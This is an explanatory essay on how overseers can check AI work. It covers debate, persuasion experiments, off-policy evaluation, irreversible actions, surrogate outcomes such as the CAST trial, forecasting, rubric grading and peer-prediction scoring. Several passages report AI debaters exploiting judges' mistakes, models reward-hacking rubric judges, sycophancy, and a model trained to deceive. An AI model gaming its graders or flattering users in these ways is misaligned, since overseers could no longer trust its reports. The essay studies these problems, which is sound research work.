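Style can also sway a judge. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) used language models to write 68 debates about four detective stories with known culprits. In 64 of them, one side framed the case early, reasoned fallaciously, used jargon or added length. Each of 369 people read one debate and named the culprit. On average, these devices shifted verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether it was right or wrong.

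The experiment was too small to establish an effect for any single device. The researchers also kept only debates in which the device had swayed at least one of six language models, so the average effect of these devices may be smaller than the experiment measured. A debater that trains against human judges could find more effective devices.

A single persuader faces no opponent who could point out such devices. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, then discussed it by text with an AI system or a person. Randomly chosen laypeople moved their partners 4.7 points, and AI moved them 8.2 points more than those laypeople did. AI also moved partners 5.6 points more than laypeople who had made it through a four-round persuasion tournament. These positions have no agreed right answer, so the experiment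 measures influence rather than error. It still gives an overseer reason to be wary of relying on one system's account of its own work.

### Experiments with model judges

Replacing the human judge with a weaker AI model would make debate much cheaper, but the results are mixed. When Carro and colleagues gave their debates to several models, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 also fell, from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

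Adding more judges did not reliably help. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels with a mix of models and simulated backgrounds, they gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. Discussion therefore tended to spread errors among identical judges and was more likely to correct them in varied panels.

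*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that debaters were more persuasive to a model judge when they argued for positions they held themselves, a result that favours honesty. Training could weaken that advantage, since it rewards whatever wins. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which Wells and colleagues trained debaters on mathematical problems before a weaker model judge. Accuracy rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. In another 2026 experiment, Kenton and colleagues found that training by debate led to less reward hacking than standard training on AI feedback. Reward hacking is when a system earns a high score without doing the intended task.

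## Actions whose effects take years to appear

In the debate experiments, researchers scored the judges against known answers. For many decisions that people might hand to an AI system, nobody knows the answer yet. Suppose a government lets an AI system set its research budget for the next 20 years. Each year the system gives the main grant to either basic research or applied development, depending on current conditions, aiming to make the country as productive as possible by year 20. A minister has to decide now whether to accept the system's policy, meaning its rule for choosing each year's grant.

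One obstacle to verification is delay, which alone makes checking slow but not impossible. Someone who buys a 20-year bond will eventually find out whether the issuer repays it. But until a result arrives, a minister can't use it to correct a policy, and a developer can't use it to train a better system.

Even when the result arrives, it may reveal little about the policy's effect. If productivity has risen 30% by year 20, it might have risen 40% under a different budget, and nobody can observe that alternative. The same attribution problem affects decisions whose results appear sooner. A central bank that cuts interest rates can measure inflation a year later, but it can't measure what inflation would have been without the cut.

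The action may also be irreversible. If the policy closes laboratories and their staff move abroad, a later government can't get them back by restoring the grant. Some irreversible mistakes are obvious immediately, as when a system deletes the only copy of a set of measurements, but the overseer still can't undo them.

A randomised experiment can show whether an action caused an outcome if there are many similar units to experiment on. For example, a ministry could choose by lottery which laboratories get a new kind of grant, then compare them with the laboratories that don't. It can't do this with a national policy, because there are only about 200 countries and it can't assign policies to other countries.

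### Judging a policy from past records

Instead of waiting, the minister could look at what happened when other people made similar choices. Researchers call this off-policy evaluation, which means estimating how well one policy would do from records of decisions made under another.

Suppose the records came from past governments that chose between the two grants by tossing a coin every year. The coin rules out hidden reasons for their choices, so attribution is no longer a problem. But a record is direct evidence of how the AI system's policy would turn out only if all 20 choices match the ones the policy would have made. Each choice matches with probability 1/2, so only 1 record in 1,048,576 (2²⁰) matches on all 20.

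The standard method, importance sampling, weights each record by how much more likely it is under the target policy than under the policy that produced it. Here a matching record gets a weight of 1,048,576 and every other record gets 0. The estimate is right on average, but with a few thousand records it is almost always zero and, very occasionally, enormous. If outcomes are scored from 0 to 1, reducing the standard error to 0.1 can take about 100 matching records, which means collecting about 105 million records. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (Yin, Wang and Wang, 2025) reviews the research on this exponential growth, known as the curse of horizon.

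Cleverer statistics can't remove the curse without further assumptions. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) proves a lower bound on the variance of every unbiased estimate, meaning every estimate that is right on average, when different histories never lead to the same situation. Yin and colleagues give a version that also covers histories that merge:

n · Var(v̂) ≥ Σₜ E[wₜ² σₜ²]

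n is the number of records, and v̂ is the estimate of the policy's value. The weight wₜ is how many times more often the target policy reaches a given situation and takes a given action in year t than the recorded policy does. σₜ² is the variance of what follows, and E is an average over the records.

If histories never merge, only one record in 2ᵗ has matched so far. wₜ is 2ᵗ for that record and 0 for the rest, so the average of wₜ² is 2ᵗ. With the same variance σ² every year, the sum over 20 years is about 2.1 million times σ². If histories do merge, and the target policy never reaches any combination of situation and action more than four times as often as the records do, the average of wₜ² is at most 4 and the sum is at most 80 times σ².

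### What extra structure makes possible

Different histories can be treated as the same when a short description of the present, called the state, contains everything about the past that affects the future. Suppose a country's scientific capacity had ten levels and nothing else mattered. An analyst would only have to learn what each of the two grants does at each level in each of the 20 years, which makes 400 combinations. Every record provides evidence about 20 of them, even if its other choices differ from those of the policy being evaluated. If all the combinations were equally common, 10,000 records would provide 500 observations of each. Yin and colleagues show that the squared error of the best methods of this kind grows only with the square of the number of steps, provided the records cover every state that the policy would reach.

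An analyst can't describe a country's science with ten levels, so in practice they would summarise its state with features such as the number of graduates or patents. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, assumed that a weighted sum of d features gives the exact long-run value of any policy, and that the records cover every feature well. They proved that even under these assumptions, a rough estimate of one policy's value can require a number of samples that grows as (d/2)^H, where H is the number of steps. With 10 features and 20 steps, (d/2)^H is about 95 trillion.

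The constructed hard cases have only two actions and a modest number of states, some of which are missing from the records. They are hard because the analyst estimates the value of the last step, uses that to estimate the step before, and continues back to the start, and each step back can magnify the error. The same assumptions make the problem easy when there is only one step.

Wang and colleagues say it would help if the features were rich enough to express every intermediate calculation as well as the final values, or if the records came from a policy close to the one being evaluated. The second condition favours small changes. A ministry can judge a budget that resembles past budgets far better than a new kind of budget, but a government would probably turn to an AI system in the hope of finding policies that nobody had tried.

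Part of the state, such as how close a field is to a breakthrough, may also be hidden. *Statistical Tractability of Off-policy Evaluation of History-dependent Policies in POMDPs* (Zhang and Jiang, 2025) studies this case for policies that respond to the whole history of observations. It proves that no method can accurately estimate how well such a policy would perform from a polynomial number of records if the only information it uses about the policy is what the policy would do in the recorded histories. In some of the same settings, a method that first fits a model of the world to the records succeeds, because it also uses what the policy would do in histories that never happened.

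A policy is easy to query when it is software. But the guarantee holds only if the true world is among the candidate models, and nobody can promise that for an economy. Zhang and Jiang also leave open the case where past decisions depended on history and observations reveal the hidden state only gradually, which they conjecture is intractable. Real government budgets seem to be an example of this case.

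These results are about judging a policy that somebody has already proposed. Finding a good policy in old records is a different task, with a barrier of its own. Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, consider records from a policy that was fixed before data collection began. To find a policy within ε of the best one, the number of recorded episodes has to grow in proportion to

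A^min(S−1, H) / ε²

for A actions, S states and H steps. With two actions and 20 steps, the numerator is only 16 if the world has 5 states, but it is 1,048,576 if the world has 21 or more. An experimenter who can choose each action in the light of earlier results needs only a polynomial number of episodes. So if an AI system reports that it derived a 20-year policy from historical data alone, the minister should ask what it assumed about the world to make that possible.

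### Acts that nobody can undo

Experiments can answer questions that old records can't, but only if the experimenter can recover from a failed experiment. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, explains the problem using two imaginary worlds that look identical until the agent acts. In one, action *a* earns a reward of 1 every time, while action *b* leads to a trap where the reward is 0 forever. In the other, the effects of *a* and *b* are swapped.

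A rule that chooses action a with probability p on its first move falls into the trap with probability 1 − p in one world and p in the other. At least one of these probabilities is 1/2 or more, so no rule does well in both worlds. Neither greater intelligence nor a debate between two AI systems would help, because there is no evidence about which world they are in.

A minister can usually refuse a proposal and keep the present policy, which makes the choice less stark. Suppose the present policy is worth 0.5 a year, and an irreversible reform would be worth 1 a year in a good world and 0 in a bad one. Refusing in the good world or accepting in the bad one loses 0.5 a year compared with the better choice. A minister who accepts with probability p therefore loses an average of 0.5(1 − p) a year in the good world and 0.5p in the bad one, so the loss is at least 0.25 a year in one of them. Always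 refusing still secures 0.5 a year, unless the present policy is itself heading for disaster.

Two real possibilities rarely look exactly alike before the act. Scientific theory, small reversible trials and the experience of other countries can help tell them apart, so the argument applies only to differences that remain hidden until the act. Those differences may still be large for an unprecedented act, such as deploying a new kind of AI system that nobody could later withdraw.

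*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) groups approaches to irreversible errors by their assumptions. Most learning theory assumes that an agent can make up for any error later, or that its environment sometimes resets. Some work assumes the agent knows enough in advance to avoid every disaster. A smaller body of work lets the agent ask a mentor for help.

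Kosoy's own algorithm takes this last approach. The agent keeps a list of hypotheses about the world and drops those that become too improbable. It takes an action on its own only if the action is safe under every remaining hypothesis, and otherwise lets an advisor choose. The advisor must never enter a trap and must have at least a small chance of picking the best action. Making the planning horizon 16 times as long only doubles the bound on the number of requests for help, so the agent needs help relatively less often as it plans further ahead.

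That result requires a finite number of states, whereas Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many. Their agent asks for help when a situation is unlike any it has met, and otherwise relies on what it learned in similar ones. Under standard assumptions, its average shortfall compared with the mentor and its rate of requests both approach zero over time. Some such assumption is necessary, since Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that in general an algorithm must either ask constantly or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe.

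All these guarantees depend on a mentor who already knows which actions are safe. An experienced surgeon could be that mentor for a surgical robot. For the research budget, the mentor would be the minister, who wanted the AI system's advice because they don't know whether closing the laboratories is safe.

### Surrogate outcomes

If the minister can't wait for the real outcome, she can use a surrogate outcome, which is an earlier measurement used in its place. For the research budget, she might count publications after two years instead of discoveries after 20.

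In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for when this is legitimate. Once the surrogate is known, the treatment must provide no further information about the final outcome:

A ⊥ Y | S, X

A is the treatment, Y is the final outcome, S is the surrogate, and X is what was known about each unit before treatment. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and the bar means "given". The condition requires that if two laboratories were alike at the start and have published equally after two years, knowing which one had the new grant does not help predict their discoveries.

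*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains what the criterion excludes. The treatment must not affect the final outcome by any route that bypasses the surrogate. There must also be no unmeasured common cause of the surrogate and the outcome, such as a talented director whose laboratory both publishes more and discovers more. A single measurement seldom captures every route, so Susan Athey and her co-authors proposed combining many of them into a surrogate index:

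1. Use historical data to fit a function that predicts the long-term outcome from the early measurements.
2. Run a randomised experiment with the new treatment and take the early measurements.
3. Apply the function to each unit, and compare the average prediction for the treated units with the average for the rest.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists the method's assumptions. The experiment must assign treatment fairly, Prentice's criterion must hold for the early measurements taken together, and the link between early and late outcomes must be the same in the experiment as in the historical data. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) calls this last requirement comparability.

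For example, suppose that 30% of laboratories with many early publications later made a major discovery, compared with 10% of other laboratories. In a lottery for a new grant, 60% of the winners publish many papers in the first two years, compared with 40% of the losers. The index predicts discoveries at 22% of the winning laboratories and 18% of the losing ones, so the grant appears to raise the discovery rate by 4 percentage points.

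But the grant might pay for each paper, and the winners might respond by splitting their work into smaller papers. If only 15% of the prolific winners then make a discovery, the rate among all winners is 13%, which is 5 percentage points lower than among the losers. Statisticians call it the surrogate paradox when a treatment improves the early measurement but harms the final outcome.

### How well surrogates have worked

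Online companies have the most experience with surrogates, because the largest run tens of thousands of experiments a year and sometimes let one continue long enough to check the surrogate against the long-term outcome. Some surrogates have done very well. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), after the first month, estimates from a surrogate index using early data were indistinguishable from the effect on revenue over 18 months.

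*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) compares the index's predictions from two weeks of data with two-month results at Netflix. Of the changes that Netflix would have approved using the index, 79% also qualified for approval on the two-month results. Using the index, Netflix would have approved 65% of all the changes that qualified on those results. This accuracy is useful to a company that can run more tests to make up for the changes it misses, but much less useful to a ministry with only one decision to make.

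*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 experts, mostly from online platforms. The experts largely agreed that an effect seldom changes from good to bad over time. Facebook did see such a change when it switched off some of its quality filters, including the one against clickbait, for a random group of users. Those users were more active after a month but less active after two years.

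The experts preferred surrogates learned from past experiments to those learned from ordinary historical data. At the music service Pandora, researchers compared a 21-month advertising experiment with estimates from several observational methods. The estimates were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign. But few platforms have enough long experiments to learn from, and Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment. A ministry has no collection of completed 20-year experiments, so it could not find out how often its surrogates are wrong.

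### The CAST trial

The best-known failure comes from medicine. After a heart attack, some patients have extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) notes that these beats are a risk factor for cardiac death and that doctors often treated them with drugs. Suppressing the beats could reasonably be expected to save lives.

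The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this by enrolling patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress and randomly assigning them to a drug or a placebo. The researchers stopped the encainide and flecainide part of the trial early because too many patients on those drugs were dying. Journal Watch (1991), a digest of medical research, gives the final death count after an average of ten months.

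| Group | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encainide or flecainide | 755 | 63 | 8.3% |
| Placebo | 743 | 26 | 3.5% |

About 26 of the patients on the drugs would have died at the placebo rate, so the drugs probably caused about 37 deaths. Disturbed heart rhythm killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo, even though the drugs had suppressed the extra beats that were supposed to be the warning sign. The extra beats did predict death, as doctors believed, but that was not enough to meet Prentice's criterion, because the drugs also affected survival in some way that the count of extra beats did not capture.

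CAST exposed the mistake within months because deaths came quickly and the trial had a placebo group. If the harm had taken 20 years to appear, or if every patient had received the drugs, doctors might have kept prescribing them for much longer.

An AI system that chooses policies for their effect on a surrogate would probably make such failures more common. Suppose the ministry judges budgets by publications after two years, and the system searches millions of possible budgets for the one that scores best. The search will favour any budget that raises publications, whether or not it leads to discoveries. This can happen even if the system does not intend to deceive anyone.

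### Long-range forecasts

The minister could also ask for a forecast of productivity in year 20, but forecasts generally get worse the further ahead they reach. *Forecasting Revenue with its Customer-Base Drivers* (2026) tests statistical and machine-learning models on the sales of 966 companies, and finds that average error rises steadily as forecasts extend from one quarter ahead to four. Starting in the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected predictions from 284 experts on politics and economics, and found that their accuracy declined towards chance about five years out.

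Published tests of AI forecasters mostly cover much shorter periods. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026), language models predicted economic indicators in the last days before their release. One day ahead, Qwen3-235B and GPT-5 came close to the consensus of professional forecasters, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse than a simple statistical method. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) compares language models with prediction markets, where people bet on events. Some models beat the market when the event was some way off, but market prices adjusted faster to late news and were more accurate in the final hours.

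*Can LLM Improve for Expert Forecast Combination?* (2025) uses language models to combine experts' forecasts from a European Central Bank survey. One year ahead, the combined forecast was more accurate than a simple average, especially for economic growth. Two years ahead, the advantage was smaller and often too small to distinguish from chance, mainly because the experts' own forecasts were poor that far ahead.

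*Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) reports that forecasting accuracy also depends on the subject and on how the question is asked. Giving models recent news improved their forecasts in some areas and made them worse in others, partly because the models gave too much weight to rumours.

Most of these tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well forecast better. But nobody can fairly test a model's 20-year forecasts until long after the model is obsolete. A fair test uses only events that happened after the model's training data ends, since the model may have read about earlier ones. A model that has been in use for two years can therefore have a record of only about two years. The minister could treat accuracy at one year as a sign of accuracy at 20, but that is another surrogate, and nobody has tested it.

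Choosing between budgets also requires a forecast for each one, but the ministry will eventually be able to check only the forecast for the budget it adopts. A system could be right about that budget's effects and still be wrong that it was the best choice.

### Feedback time as a cost

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, put delay at the centre of an economic model of AI. For a task i, the cost of verification is

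c_H(i) = w · t_fb(i) / S_nm

where w is the wage of an expert verifier, t_fb(i) is the time until the true result appears, and S_nm is the verifier's stock of experience. The feedback time may be milliseconds for an error in a computer program and years for an investment in a new company. An expert can check the investment in an afternoon, but Catalini and colleagues count the whole period in which an error could go unnoticed, because somebody remains liable throughout. Experience lowers the cost by helping an expert anticipate the result.

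A firm can afford to verify a task only if this cost is below a budget B, so t_fb must be less than B · S_nm / w. Suppose a firm can just afford to verify work whose results appear after one year. For work whose results take 20 years, it would need 20 times the budget, or a verifier with 20 times the experience at the same wage. In practice, more experienced people charge more, so hiring them may not lower the cost.

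The cost of automating a task falls as computing power grows, and in the model it eventually falls below the wage for every task. The cost of verification does not tend to fall in the same way, so a growing number of tasks are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. The paper calls this group of tasks the "Runaway Risk Zone". Firms still have an incentive to automate them because they keep the gains while other people bear much of the risk.

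Catalini and colleagues' central assumption is that verification cost rises in exact proportion to feedback delay. They don't measure this relationship or show that it holds, and their model takes the feedback time, the wage and the verification budget as given. They point out that the first popular uses of AI were chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds. This fits the model, but early systems were also better at short tasks than long ones, which would explain the same pattern.

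The formula may also be too optimistic about long delays. In the model, people gain experience from work or simulated practice, however long the results take to appear. But judgement improves mainly when people find out whether they were right. An official who spent a 40-year career on consecutive 20-year budgets would see the final results of only two. Simulated practice would help only to the extent that the simulation was accurate, and checking its accuracy over 20 years involves the same delay.

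The model also covers only delay, since it assumes that the truth about an action is known once the feedback time has passed. By year 20 it will be clear how productive the country is, but not how productive it would have been with a different research budget. This complicates one remedy that Catalini and colleagues propose, which is to make AI providers liable for bad outcomes and let insurers price the risk. Before paying a claim, an insurer would normally need evidence that the budget decision caused the loss, and even full payment could not bring back a research community that had dispersed years before.

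## Judgements with no ground truth

Ground truth is a fact, independent of the judge's opinion, that settles whether an answer is right. A claim about what a different research budget would have achieved has a ground truth, even though nobody can check it. Some other tasks may have none. Ground truth can be missing for three reasons, and "verified" has to mean something different in each case.

### An unsigned poem, a wedding speech and a ventilator

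Some questions have a correct answer that nobody can check. Suppose a librarian asks an AI system which of four poets wrote an unsigned medieval poem. One of them did, but no record of the author survives. She can't verify the attribution directly, but she can test the system on signed poems with the names removed. If it names the right poet 95% of the time, she has some reason to believe its answer about the unsigned poem. That reason is weaker if the unsigned poem differs from the signed ones, and a poet may have left a poem unsigned because it was unlike his other work.

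Other answers are correct because of what someone prefers. If a couple asks for a wedding speech, a good speech is one that they like. Asking them is easy, but their answer can be misleading. They may be too polite to complain, they may regret the speech a week later, or the system may have talked them into liking it. If the speech also has to please eighty guests, somebody must decide how to combine their tastes.

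People also dispute whether some questions have a factual answer. Suppose a hospital asks an AI system which of two patients should get its last ventilator. Moral realists hold that this question has a right answer whatever anyone thinks, and anti-realists deny it. The hospital can check the survival rates in the advice, whether the conclusion follows from the premises, and whether the advice stays the same when the patients' names change. Advice that passes these checks may still depend on a premise that reasonable people reject, such as that a longer remaining life counts for more. For that premise, the hospital can only verify that the people with the authority to decide have accepted it.

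One task often involves facts, preferences and disputed values. In advice about treating several patients, for example, their chances of survival are facts, what each patient wants is a preference, and how to weigh one life against another is disputed. A single overall score for the advice doesn't show which part went wrong.

### How people score such work now

The oldest method is to ask people which of two responses they prefer. Developers then train a reward model to predict these choices, and train the AI system to score highly on it. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) explains that human evaluators often prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one, so this training can produce sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they seem to believe. Pleasing the reader is a source of error in a diagnosis, though it is the aim of a wedding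 speech.

A rubric makes the standard more explicit. It lists weighted criteria for one prompt, and a language model judge marks each criterion as met or not. The score is the weight of the desired features that are present plus the weight of the undesired features that are absent, divided by the total weight. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) quotes two medical criteria. One requires the response to state that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy, and the other to recommend seeing a healthcare provider.

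Suppose a response is graded out of 10, with 5 points for the plasma criterion, 3 for the recommendation and 2 for making no false claim about dosage. A response that states the plasma fact and includes the recommendation but gets the dosage wrong scores 8. A correct response without the recommendation scores 7.

### The NeurIPS experiments

Experts disagree a good deal, even though a panel of them seems a safer standard. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, tested how much its reviewers disagree in 2014 and 2021, each time sending about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) re-examine the 2014 experiment, which they had run, in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the 2021 experiment.

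| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Papers that only one committee accepted | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | about half | 50.6% |

The 2021 figure includes 118 papers that were withdrawn by their authors after the first reviews came out. The committees disagreed on 203 (27%) of the other 764. If each of those 764 papers had one correct verdict, at least 203 of the 1,528 verdicts (13%) were wrong. The true number could be much higher, because two committees can also agree on a wrong verdict.

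Not all of this disagreement is error. Beygelzimer and colleagues surveyed the senior reviewers of papers on which two committees had disagreed. In 48% of responses, the reviewers called the paper borderline. In 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right. Some disputes were about facts, such as an incorrect proof that only one committee noticed, while others were about how much a contribution was worth. In 24 cases, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions.

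The committees also had to flag papers that needed an ethics review. One flagged 23 papers and the other 22, but only 3 papers were on both lists. Chance would have produced an overlap of about 0.6 papers, so the reviewers shared some, but not much, understanding of what to look for.

Cortes and Lawrence estimated how much of a reviewer's score reflects opinions that other reviewers don't share. Their model splits each score into the paper's quality as all reviewers see it, the reviewer's general harshness, and the reviewer's own view of that paper. After they removed harshness, the other two parts had almost equal variances, 1.28 and 1.27, so about half of the remaining variation was subjective.

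They also warn against treating consistency as the goal. If both committees accepted the papers with the most references, they would agree perfectly but choose badly. As a rough outside check, they counted the papers' citations seven years later, though citations are only a proxy for merit. Among accepted papers, the correlation between review scores and citations was 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. Among rejected papers, those with higher scores tended to have more citations, so the reviewers seem to have been better at recognising weak papers than at ranking good ones.

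### Agreement between models

Language models can agree with each other far more readily than committees do and still all be wrong. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) collected eight candidate answers to each of many medical questions with answer keys. On three standard question sets, all eight answers agreed in the first round on 55–59% of questions, and 13.4–22.3% of those unanimous answers were wrong. On a much harder set, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. An overseer without the answer key could not have used unanimity to tell the wrong answers from the right ones.

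*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) defines the shared-error floor as the chance that all judges agree on the same wrong answer. It is called a floor because nothing in the judges' votes can reveal such an error. If five judges each err independently on 20% of questions, all five err on 0.03% of them. But if all five learned the same wrong answers to 10% of the questions, the floor is at least 10%, and adding more judges who learned those answers does not lower it.

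Discussion may not help either. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) found that groups of small models, with up to 9 billion parameters, sometimes reach confident agreement on false claims through discussion, and that how the models are connected has little effect on the group's conclusion. In *Unanimously Wrong*, instructing the models to play devil's advocate changed none of 746 unanimous votes. Showing them retrieved counter-evidence overturned 14.0–26.5% of the wrong votes and only 3.3–5.5% of the right ones. Whether a vote changes is therefore useful evidence about which answers to doubt, but most of the errors remain, and the method depends on a library of evidence that somebody has already checked.

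### Training on rubric scores

Errors in scoring matter more once a system trains on the scores, because the system learns to repeat whatever earns a reward. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using either a weak or a strong model as the judge. A panel of three leading models then scored the same responses against the same rubrics.

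Three panel members checked the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to mark as met. With the weak judge, the share that all three rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed at 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science. The weak judge typically gave credit when a response met only half of a two-part criterion, only implied the required claim, or discussed the right topic without making the required point. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistake about a seventh as often.

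A better judge did not solve the problem, because the rubrics were incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare responses from the medical model trained with the strong judge with those from the untrained model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when judging without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 points lower for factual correctness and 2.91 points lower for conciseness.

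The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. The trained model wrote longer responses with more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues present this link as a correlation and did not test it by changing the weights. Their panel also consists of language models, so its verdict that the responses got worse is a judgement without ground truth too, though a separate medical benchmark showed a similar pattern.

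In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Wang, Hao and colleagues planted known biases in a judge to see exactly when a model began to exploit them. They cite work from 2025 in which He and colleagues noticed models adding long evaluations of their own answers, which misled the judges.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so the model never trains on the same rubric twice. *RubricArmor* (2026) checks the rubric for defects before training. Both should make a rubric harder to exploit, but neither can show whether the rubric's author was right about what makes a good answer, which is the whole dispute in the ventilator question.

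### Prelec's Bayesian truth serum

Economists have worked on a related problem for longer: how to reward people for honest answers when nobody can check them. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposed paying for answers that are more common than people collectively predict. The method works as follows:

1. Each respondent answers a multiple-choice question and predicts what share of respondents will choose each option.
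2. The organiser works out the actual share x̄ₖ for each option k, and the geometric mean ȳₖ of the predictions for it.
3. Each respondent gets an information score for the option they chose, ln(x̄ₖ/ȳₖ). It is positive if the option was more common than predicted.
4. Each respondent also gets a prediction score, Σ x̄ₖ ln(yₖ/x̄ₖ), where yₖ is their own prediction for option k. This is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other.

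*Collective Revelation* gives the example of asking people whether they prefer red or white wine. Suppose 40% answer red, and everyone had predicted 25%. The information score is ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47 for red and ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22 for white. Everyone also loses 0.05 for the inaccurate prediction. If the information score and the prediction penalty are weighted equally, each red drinker gets 0.42 and each white drinker −0.28, and the group's scores add up to zero.

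Honesty pays because people's own opinions are evidence about other people's. Suppose everyone knows that either 70% or 30% of the population prefers red, and that both are equally likely. A red drinker treats her own taste as a sample of one, so she gives a 70% probability to the world where red is popular and predicts that 58% will choose red. A white drinker predicts 42%. When red is popular, the information scores are then 0.28 for red and −0.43 for white, and when white is popular they are the other way round. The red drinker's expected score is

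0.7 × 0.28 − 0.3 × 0.43 ≈ 0.07

if she answers honestly, and about −0.22 if she claims to prefer white. Prelec proved that honest answers maximise expected scores even for respondents who believe they are in a minority. The proof assumes many respondents who share the same beliefs about the population before they consult their own opinions.

Mytsyk and colleagues used these scores to train a language model without an answer key. They sampled 64 responses to each true-or-false question, each with an answer and a prediction, and used the score as the reward. Every training prompt included a user's opinion that pushed towards one answer. On 100 test questions, the share of answers that changed under this pressure fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. The method can't correct a false belief, because it only brings out what the model already believes. Responses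 that all report the opposite of the model's belief would also get the same scores as responses that all report it honestly, so training has to start from a model that is mostly honest.

### Peer prediction

Bayesian truth serum belongs to a family of methods called peer prediction, which score a report by its relationship to other people's reports. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapt another member of the family to long written answers:

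1. Several AI systems, the participants, answer the same question.
2. A separate model, the expert, estimates how likely one participant's answer is.
3. The expert reads a second participant's answer and estimates the likelihood again.
4. The second participant's score is the logarithm of the new probability minus the logarithm of the old one. The process repeats for every pair.

If the second answer raises the probability from 20% to 50%, its score is ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.92. If it misleads the expert and lowers the probability to 10%, its score is −0.69. The expert only has to recognise when one answer makes another less surprising, which doesn't require knowing the right answer.

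The expert can therefore be very weak. Qiu and colleagues first trained an 8-billion-parameter model to deceive, then scored its answers using peer prediction with a 0.135-billion-parameter expert. Training on those scores restored most of the lost accuracy, and worked better than having a 7-billion-parameter judge grade the answers directly. When deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the size of a direct judge, the judge did worse than guessing. Peer prediction still worked when they were more than 100 times the size of the expert.

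How well the scores track accuracy depends heavily on the subject. Across groups of questions, the correlation was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. All these questions had answer keys, so the method did badly in some subjects even where someone could check it.

### Shared errors and empty agreement

These methods reward information that participants share, and that information may be wrong. *On The Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) uses the question of which fruit Adam and Eve ate. Many people and models answer that it was an apple, but the Bible doesn't specify the fruit. Suppose 80% of respondents say "apple" while the group predicts 90%. The correct answer then has a 20% share, twice the predicted 10%, and scores ln(0.20/0.10) = 0.69. The method works here because the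 people who know the correct answer also know that most others get it wrong.

Now suppose that everyone answers honestly, 95% say "apple", and the group predicts that 85% will, because people expect more dissenters than there are. The false answer, "apple", scores ln(0.95/0.85) = 0.11, and the true one scores ln(0.05/0.15) = −1.10, so the method penalizes the respondents who are right.

A different failure is empty agreement, in which every respondent gives the same answer and predicts that everyone else will. Bayesian truth serum then gives each respondent a score of ln(1/1) = 0, so it doesn't reward unanimity. But training doesn't move away from unanimity either, because no response scores higher than another. Two of the training runs by Mytsyk and colleagues got stuck in this state.

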